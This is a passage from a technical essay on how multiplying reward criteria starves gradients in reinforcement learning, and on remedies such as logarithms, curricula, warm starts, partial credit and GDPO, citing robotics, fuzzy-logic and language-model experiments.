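which is the chance of at least one success, divided by the success rate. For p = 1/32 and N = 8, the result is about 7 and not 32. When one of the five criteria passes only 1% of the time, the true logarithm would multiply the gradient by 1,600, but groups of eight multiply it by at most 8. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the same estimator and the same zero when no trial succeeds.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe following the true logarithm by sampling until a set number of answers are correct. Each correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average, or 1,600 in the last example. If the model can't produce a correct answer, the sampling never ends. They conclude that no refinement of policy gradients solves this problem when neither the model nor the engineer can supply correct answers.

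Davis and Recht also see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. For a single question, every increasing function of the success rate has the same maximiser, but with several questions, the choice of function affects which questions training favours. Raising the success rate on one question from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to its logarithm, while raising another from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59, although the second change produces 40 times as many additional correct answers.

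That emphasis on hard questions can still help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports efficiency gains of up to 20 times over GRPO on mathematical problems when the model makes many attempts at each question and a perfect checker picks out a correct one, so that even occasional success on a hard question is valuable. The rewards were either right or wrong, so the result supports rescaling rare successes in general but doesn't show the effect of doing so on a product of several criteria.

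### Evidence from fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic is a more direct test, because it often computes "and" as a product of differentiable factors. Van Krieken and colleagues object that when two statements are both nearly false, the product has only a small slope with respect to each truth value, though this is when those values most need to change. For "for all" statements, which multiply the truth values of many cases, they recommend the logarithm of the product, which they note resembles cross-entropy.

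They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the training images. Logical rules, such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit", provided extra training signal from the unlabelled images. A network trained without the rules reached 95.2% accuracy. Adding the rules raised accuracy to 96.3% when the log-product was used to combine the cases, but lowered it to 86.6% when the minimum was used, since the minimum gives a gradient to only one case at a time.

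The logarithm was not essential to the improvement, since a formula based on the root-mean-square error, which uses no logarithm, reached 96.2%. Van Krieken and colleagues left out the plain product over all cases because it would round to zero. Their results therefore show that the log-product makes a long product usable, but not how much it improves training where the plain product can still be computed.

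In another of their results, on a task about pairs of digits that add up to nine, the accuracy of the product formulas depended on the formulas they were combined with. Using the product for "and" gave only 20.3% accuracy, while a clipped sum gave 97.0%, but the experiment changed the formulas for "and" and "or" together. The same two product formulas reached 96.1% on this task when combined with different formulas for "if … then" and "there exists", so multiplication alone did not cause the failure.

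*logLTN*, by Badreddine and colleagues, keeps the entire calculation in logarithms. Van Krieken and colleagues' version takes the logarithm only at the outermost "for all", so it can't directly handle a formula with a "for all" inside an "or". *logLTN* also averages the logarithms of the cases instead of adding them, which turns the product into a geometric mean. The paper compares methods on sorting 801 gene-expression samples into five clusters, scored from about 0 for random groupings to 1 for perfect ones, and on recognising digits from the sums of two-digit numbers.

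| Method | Clustering score | Accuracy on sums, 1,500 examples | Accuracy on sums, 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier log-product method | 0.37 | 88.4% | 95.4% |
| logLTN with added logarithms | 0.36 | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| logLTN with averaged logarithms | 0.71 | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| Smooth minimum, mild | 0.71 | 62.8% | 80.3% |
| Smooth minimum, strict | 0.62 | 30.5% | 95.1% |

In clustering, one rule required every cluster to contain at least one sample, and its logarithm had five terms. Another required every sample to belong to a cluster, and its logarithm had 801. When the method added the logarithms, the second rule had about 160 times the weight of the first, and training ignored the first. Averaging them instead avoided this problem. A designer who takes the logarithm of a product faces the same issue if some requirements contribute many more factors than others.

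The sums provide some evidence that logarithms themselves help. With 1,500 examples, all three log-product methods reached about 88%, while the smooth minimum, which avoids logarithms, varied enormously between runs and had a poor average because some runs failed almost completely. But again, none of the alternatives was a plain product.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) compares a plain product with a version labelled "Product-log" in networks that learned to recognise digits from sums. The plain product had the highest mean accuracy over ten runs at 91.7%, compared with 90.5% for "Product-log", 87.5% for a clipped sum and 82.9% for the minimum.

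The gap of 1.2 points is not evidence that logarithms hurt, because it can't come from a different objective. "Product-log" adds the logarithms and then converts the total back into a product, so it has the same value and gradient as the plain product, apart from rounding. Takemura and Inoue explain the plain product's success by the short rules and plentiful training signal, which seldom leave a factor near zero. They trained every version with cross-entropy loss, which probably helped too. It takes the logarithm of the final truth value, so when a statement should be true, the loss already divides the gradient by that value.

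## Curricula, warm starts and partial credit

A designer can keep the full product as the goal and change how training gets there, rather than changing the objective with floors or logarithms. A curriculum begins with an easier version of the objective or the task, and a warm start begins with worked examples. Partial credit rewards trials that meet only some of the criteria, either temporarily or throughout training. These methods are meant to get every factor above zero before training relies on the product alone.

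### Loosening a tolerance and then tightening it

Many scores depend on an error e and on a width w, which sets how much error the score tolerates:

f = exp(−(e/w)²)

The size of the slope along the error is 2e/w² × f.

| Error | Score, width 1 | Slope, width 1 | Score, width 3 | Slope, width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

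At an error of 3, the score is almost flat with a width of 1, and its slope is about 330 times as large with a width of 3. The score is also about 3,000 times as high with the larger width, which increases the other factors' gradients by the same ratio. If the error can move freely and the other factors are 1, gradient ascent takes about 260 units of time to reduce the error from 3 to 1 with a width of 1, and about 8 with a width of 3.

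Once the error is small, the wide score does little to reduce it further. With a width of 3, an error of 1 lowers the product by only 11%, so a policy can give up precision for a small gain on another factor. With a width of 1, the same error lowers the product by 63%. The designer therefore has to reduce the width at some point. For any given error, the slope is steepest when the width equals the error, so the two should shrink roughly together. If the width drops to 1 while the error is still 3, the score falls to nearly zero and training stalls again.

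### The lunar robot

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* trains a four-legged robot in simulated lunar gravity to bring the tip of its arm to a target position and orientation up to 2.5 metres away. The position score is exp(−error/width), where the width depends on the current error instead of the training step and shrinks in stages as the error falls. At an error of 2.5 metres, the score would be about 10⁻¹¹ with a fixed width of 0.1 metres, but 0.37 with a width of 2.5 metres.

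The task reward multiplies the position and orientation scores into a pose score, then multiplies that by a score for how close the robot's body is to the target. Suppose the body's score is 0.1 when the robot is far away. Raising the pose score from 0.2 to 0.4 then adds only 0.02 to the reward, compared with 0.2 once the body is close enough to score 1. This starvation of the pose score makes the robot walk toward the target before reaching, without a programmed switch between the two.

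The robot can learn to walk first only because the wide setting keeps the pose score well above zero. The pose score multiplies the gradient of the body's score, so a pose score of 10⁻¹¹ would leave almost no reward for walking either. The paper's explanation is incomplete because it omits this condition. It says that the pose score is uniformly small at a distance, so the body's score supplies nearly all of the gradient.

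When the width depends on the error, the score can drop as the error shrinks. For example, if the width halves from 1 metre to 0.5 when the error falls below 0.5 metres, the position score drops from 0.61 just outside that limit to 0.37 just inside it, and doesn't return to 0.61 until the error reaches 0.25 metres. A policy could therefore learn to stop just outside the limit. Narrowing the width according to the training step instead avoids these drops within a trial, but the designer has to guess how quickly the error will fall. The robot's reward may have had such drops, but the robot still became precise, with average errors of 3.2 centimetres and 6.8 degrees after training.

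The robot also trained on nearby targets before distant ones, and moved to harder terrain when its average error fell below 0.15 metres. Another schedule increased the penalty for violating minor safety limits, such as the one on speed. Each violation multiplies all later reward by a factor below 1, and the lowest possible value of this factor for minor limits fell from 0.95 to 0.75 over the first 60% of training. Ten time steps of the worst violation, a fifth of a second in total, left 60% of the later reward at the start of training but only 6% after the change. The milder penalty at the start was meant to keep the robot from settling early on overly cautious behaviour. The ablation tested the safety limits themselves, so it doesn't show how much any of these schedules helped.

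### Adding factors one at a time

A designer can also leave some factors out at first and add them later. To phase in a factor f gradually, the designer can replace it with a + (1 − a)f and lower a from 1, where f has no effect, to 0, where it counts in full. Raising f to a power that grows from 0 to 1 works too, but not if f is exactly zero, because every positive power of zero is zero.

While a factor is missing from the product, nothing in the objective keeps its score from falling. Suppose a drone first learns only to follow commands, and flies so roughly that its smoothness score is 0.01. If smoothness then enters the product in full, the training signal for following commands falls to a hundredth of its previous size. The designer should check the missing factor's score before adding it, and keep *a* high until that score has risen.

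Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, ran a controlled test of this kind of curriculum on simulated robots, although their reward was a weighted sum. They divided the reward into terms for completing the task and terms for behaviour, such as moving smoothly and saving energy. In the curriculum, they trained on the task terms alone until progress levelled off, then gradually added the behaviour terms.

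| Tasks | Measure | Full reward from the start | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with a robot arm | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Steering a mobile robot | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Twelve standard control tasks | Average task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |

The gains probably arise because penalties on movement discourage a robot from trying the movements it needs to learn. The time of the switch mattered little as long as the first phase was long enough. Switching after 250,000 steps did worse than switching later, but better than using the full reward throughout. Switching at a fixed threshold was less reliable, because on a swimming task the policy never reached the threshold and the second phase never began.

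The curriculum did not remove the conflict between the terms. When the behaviour terms made up 75% of the reward, success on the arm tasks fell to nearly zero with or without the curriculum. Freitag and colleagues also cite a study of automated trucks by Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, which found a three-stage reward curriculum largely ineffective.

An abrupt switch did almost as well as a gradual one in these experiments, but it would be riskier with a product, because a behaviour score of zero makes the whole product zero, whereas in a sum it removes only that term's contribution. Freitag and colleagues stored the task and behaviour rewards of every trial separately, so they could recalculate the total reward of old trials whenever the weights changed. A designer who stores each factor separately can do the same for a product.

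Evidence from molecule design is less detailed but closer to product-form objectives. REINVENT is an open-source program that learns to generate candidate drug molecules, and *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* describes how it can combine a molecule's scores as a weighted product. In *Improving de novo molecular design with curriculum learning*, Guo, Fialkova and colleagues added a curriculum to REINVENT and reported faster learning and better output than with standard reinforcement learning. Gradient starvation is one possible reason for the difference, but slow learning on complex design problems has other causes too.

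### Starting with easier tasks

Easier tasks raise the pass rates without changing the reward. If five independent criteria each pass half the time, 22% of groups of eight trials contain a trial that passes all five. On an easier task where each criterion passes 80% of the time, 96% of groups do. Training on the easier task helps with the harder one only if both need the same skill.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows how much the choice of easier task matters. The hard problem was to find a path through a graph whose central node has ten branches, and every standard method tested in the paper had failed on it. Mixing in problems with five branches and shorter paths allowed the model to solve it. Two other mixtures failed, and in both the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy problems. In one of these, the central node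 of the easy problems had only two branches, so the model could solve them without exploring many branches.

An average reward can hide this failure. A designer who tracks the success rate on the hard tasks separately can see whether the easier tasks are helping. The easier tasks can be removed once most groups on the hard tasks contain a success.

### Warm starts from worked examples

Supervised training on worked examples directly raises the probability of the example answers, so it has a gradient even when every sampled trial scores zero. Suppose that four independent criteria each pass 90% of the time and a fifth passes 1% of the time. Only 5% of groups of eight trials contain one that passes all five. If a warm start raises the fifth pass rate to 20%, 68% of groups do, and the objective's slope with respect to each of the other four pass rates becomes 20 times as large.

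Each example should meet all the criteria. If half are complete but too long, and the other half are brief but incomplete, a model that copies them will meet each criterion half the time and never meet both.

Razin and colleagues tested how much supervised training a warm start needs. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning alone ended with an average training reward of 0.10, while a full warm start followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. When they cut the supervised phase to 1% of the inputs and 40% of the training steps, the final reward was still 96% of what the full warm start achieved.

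The small warm start was enough because the model mainly had to learn to answer the question instead of continuing the input text. Afterwards, far fewer inputs had nearly identical rewards across their sampled outputs, and reinforcement learning added 5 to 18 times as much reward as it did without a warm start. A criterion that requires a new skill, not just a new format, may need many more examples.

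Common tuning changes didn't help. A larger step size leaves inputs with tiny gradients just as far behind the others. More random sampling produces more varied outputs, but a language model has so many possible outputs that the extra variety rarely includes a good one. The experiments used small and medium-sized models and single rewards, so the 1% figure is not a general rule for product-form objectives.

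Supervised training can also damage other abilities. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Command R7B on a stronger model's answers to instruction-following prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 87.6% to 83.6%, while reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompts raised it to 89.6%. They used supervised training as an alternative to reinforcement learning, not as a short warm start, but the result is still a reason to keep the warm start short. The designer can stop it when enough groups contain a success.

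### Averaging the criteria

The simplest form of partial credit replaces the product of pass/fail criteria with their average. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls the product "all-or-nothing" and the average the "constraint satisfaction rate". With n criteria, the average has a slope of 1/n with respect to each pass rate, so a low pass rate on one criterion can't shrink the gradient for another.

The drawback of averaging is that one failed criterion no longer cancels the whole reward. An answer that meets four of five criteria earns 0.8 instead of 0. Dash and colleagues call this difference the relaxation gap. Like other sums of pass rates, the average can favour a policy that never fully succeeds.

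Averaging also helps when the judge makes mistakes. Dash and colleagues compared asking a language model whether an answer meets every requirement with asking it about each requirement separately and averaging the verdicts. They tested GPT-OSS-20B as the judge on answers from the untrained model. It correctly identified 48% of fully correct answers and 66% of failed ones when it gave a single overall verdict. When it judged each requirement separately, it correctly identified 87% of the requirements that were met and 72% of those that weren't.

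The table uses these figures to calculate the average squared difference between each reward and the strict target, which is 1 if an answer meets all five requirements and 0 otherwise. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent and equally common for all failed answers.

| Requirements met | Error of one overall verdict | Error of the average of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
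| 0 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The average is a much more reliable measure for full successes and clear failures than for near misses, where the relaxation gap is largest. Checking more requirements reduces the noise but not this gap.

Dash and colleagues then trained Command R7B with GRPO on both kinds of reward. They tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using exactly three bullet points.

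| Judge | Overall verdict | Average over the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The untrained model already succeeded on 73.9% of the prompts, so there was little gradient starvation to correct. Averaging helped with the weaker judge but not with the stronger one, which suggests that most of its benefit came from reducing noise.

Checklist quality also mattered. With the smaller judge and a shorter training run, checklists written by the untrained model led to a score of 75.1%, compared with 82.4% for checklists from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

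*AdvancedIF* (2025) provides evidence against partial credit. It trained Llama 4 Maverick with a strict reward for meeting every criterion, a reward for the average share of criteria met, and an equal mixture of the two. Answers met every criterion 58.1% of the time after training with the strict reward and 53.6% with the average, compared with 51.4% before training. The paper reports 55.7% for the mixture, but the mixture's scores on the three parts of the benchmark average only 52.8%. Both figures are below the strict reward's result. However, this model was not starved, since about half of its answers already met every criterion before training.

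*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports the opposite result in a setting where successes were rarer. A right-or-wrong reward left most sampled groups without a useful signal, while scoring each criterion separately led to steady improvement and the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Together, these experiments suggest using partial credit when all-zero groups are common and the strict reward when they are not.

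### Keeping partial credit below a full pass

The version of Soft-SVeRL in which the model judges its own answers keeps part of the veto. A full pass earns 1, and any other answer earns β times the share of criteria it meets, where β is a number between 0 and 1. For pass/fail criteria, this is the same as mixing the average and the product:

reward = β × average + (1 − β) × product

The slope along each pass rate is therefore β/n + (1 − β)Mᵢ. With β = 0.1 and five independent criteria, four passing half the time and one passing 1% of the time, the slope for each of the four is 0.021, compared with 0.00125 with β = 0. The mixture in *AdvancedIF* follows the same formula with β = 0.5.

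GRPO makes a small β more useful than these slopes suggest. If every answer in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so the best failed answer gets as large an advantage with β = 0.01 as with β = 1. In a group that contains a full pass, a small β keeps the reward of every failed answer far below that of the pass. The designer can lower β to zero later in training to restore the full product, but starvation returns if most groups still contain no full pass.

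*Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for evidence, grants partial credit only to correct answers. When all answers could earn partial credit, some wrong answers received positive advantages in groups with few correct ones, which were common early in training. Restricting credit to correct answers is another hard answer gate, so groups with only wrong answers get no signal from the partial credit.

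### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes how GRPO compares answers by calculating a separate advantage for each reward instead of one from the combined reward. It then adds these advantages together and rescales the sum across the whole batch.

Suppose one answer meets only the first of two criteria and another meets neither. The product of the scores is zero for both, so the pair gives GRPO no training signal. GDPO still favours the answer that meets the first criterion. The pair gives it no signal for the second criterion, which both answers fail, but that failure doesn't prevent learning on the first.

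GDPO removes the veto completely, because a high advantage on one reward can make up for low advantages on others. It also gives extra weight to rare successes. Suppose that in a group of eight, one answer alone meets a rare criterion but fails two others that half the group meets. GRPO's formula, applied to each criterion separately, gives this answer advantages of 2.65, −1 and −1. Their sum is positive, so training reinforces the answer despite its two failures.

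Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on sums of rewards, not products, so their results don't show whether GDPO fixes starvation. In one experiment, the model DeepSeek-R1-7B earned one reward for solving maths problems correctly and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. In a second version, only correct answers could earn the length reward. The table gives the results on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

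| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When even wrong answers could earn the length reward by being short, both methods produced shorter but less accurate answers. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and with GDPO the model became more accurate than it was before training. This answer gate on the length reward restores part of the veto, but it also brings back some starvation when every answer is wrong. The missing length signal doesn't stop the model from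 learning to solve the problem, because correctness has a separate reward.
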